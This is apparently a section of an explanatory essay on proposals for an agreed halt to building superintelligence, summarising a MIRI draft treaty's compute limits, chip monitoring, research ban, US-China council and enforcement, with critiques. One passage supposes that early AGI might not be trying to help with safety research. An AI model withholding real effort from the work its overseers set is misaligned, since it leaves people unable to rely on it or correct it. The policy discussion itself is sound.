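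### An agreed halt

The remaining option is for nobody to build superintelligence yet. An early draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), borrowed from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties to propose a worldwide moratorium. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, offer a much more detailed text. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction if developers build it with current methods. Their draft has three main restrictions:

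- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations. Runs above 10²² need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors.
- Owners must place any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, in a monitored site.
- Governments must ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes violations harder to detect.

People could go on using existing models. But the training limit is a thousand times lower than the one in Forethought's treaty, and DeepSeek's R1 model of January 2025 already took about four times the computing it would allow. The limit on unmonitored chips helps enforce the training limit, since 16 H100s would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations even at full theoretical speed. The research ban is the most controversial part, and MIRI's team admits that such bans are normally a bad idea. They include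 it because better algorithms would otherwise make the training limit less and less effective, until inspectors had to monitor home computers.

The United States and China would run the agreement through an Executive Council that acts only by consensus. The council could later admit other members, but at first two governments could change the treaty for everyone. MIRI's team argues that no agreement can work without these two countries and that a small council can act quickly. In an emergency, a technical body under the council could tighten the limits immediately, but the tighter limits would last only 30 days without the council's approval.

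A short-notice inspection of a suspicious site needs the council's approval, and because the council decides by consensus, either government could veto an inspection on its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives the host no such veto. The draft partly makes up for this by letting each country continue its own intelligence gathering, protecting whistleblowers and stationing inspectors at declared training sites.

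As a last resort, any member could use cyberattacks or military force against a project that was trying to build superintelligence. Other members would promise not to treat a proportionate attack as aggression. This resembles the deterrence by sabotage that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe, but adds written rules about when an attack is justified. The rules might prevent some misunderstandings, but it is hard to imagine either China or the United States accepting a strike by the other on one of its data centres because a treaty allowed it. A member could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters first and could still be attacked afterwards.

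Critics also worry about surveillance, since governments would track researchers as well as chips. MIRI's team replies that the present course is more dangerous to freedom because one to ten people might end up controlling superintelligence. That comparison depends on superintelligence being close and controllable, but a government could misuse its powers to monitor researchers even if superintelligence were neither.

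Another objection is that a short pause might be enough if AI could do the safety research. MIRI's team considers relying on this an irresponsible gamble, because early AGI might be unable to solve the problem or might not be trying to help. They want a halt that could last for decades, until researchers have a record of solving such problems and broadly agree on the methods. Because the halt would have no fixed end date, each government would have to keep deciding whether it feared a secret foreign project more than a domestic accident.

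MIRI's team accepts that the political will for a halt does not exist. They suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and adding restrictions as governments become more worried. The incident channel between the United States and China could be an early step, but President Trump's opposition to global regulation is an obstacle to the later restrictions.
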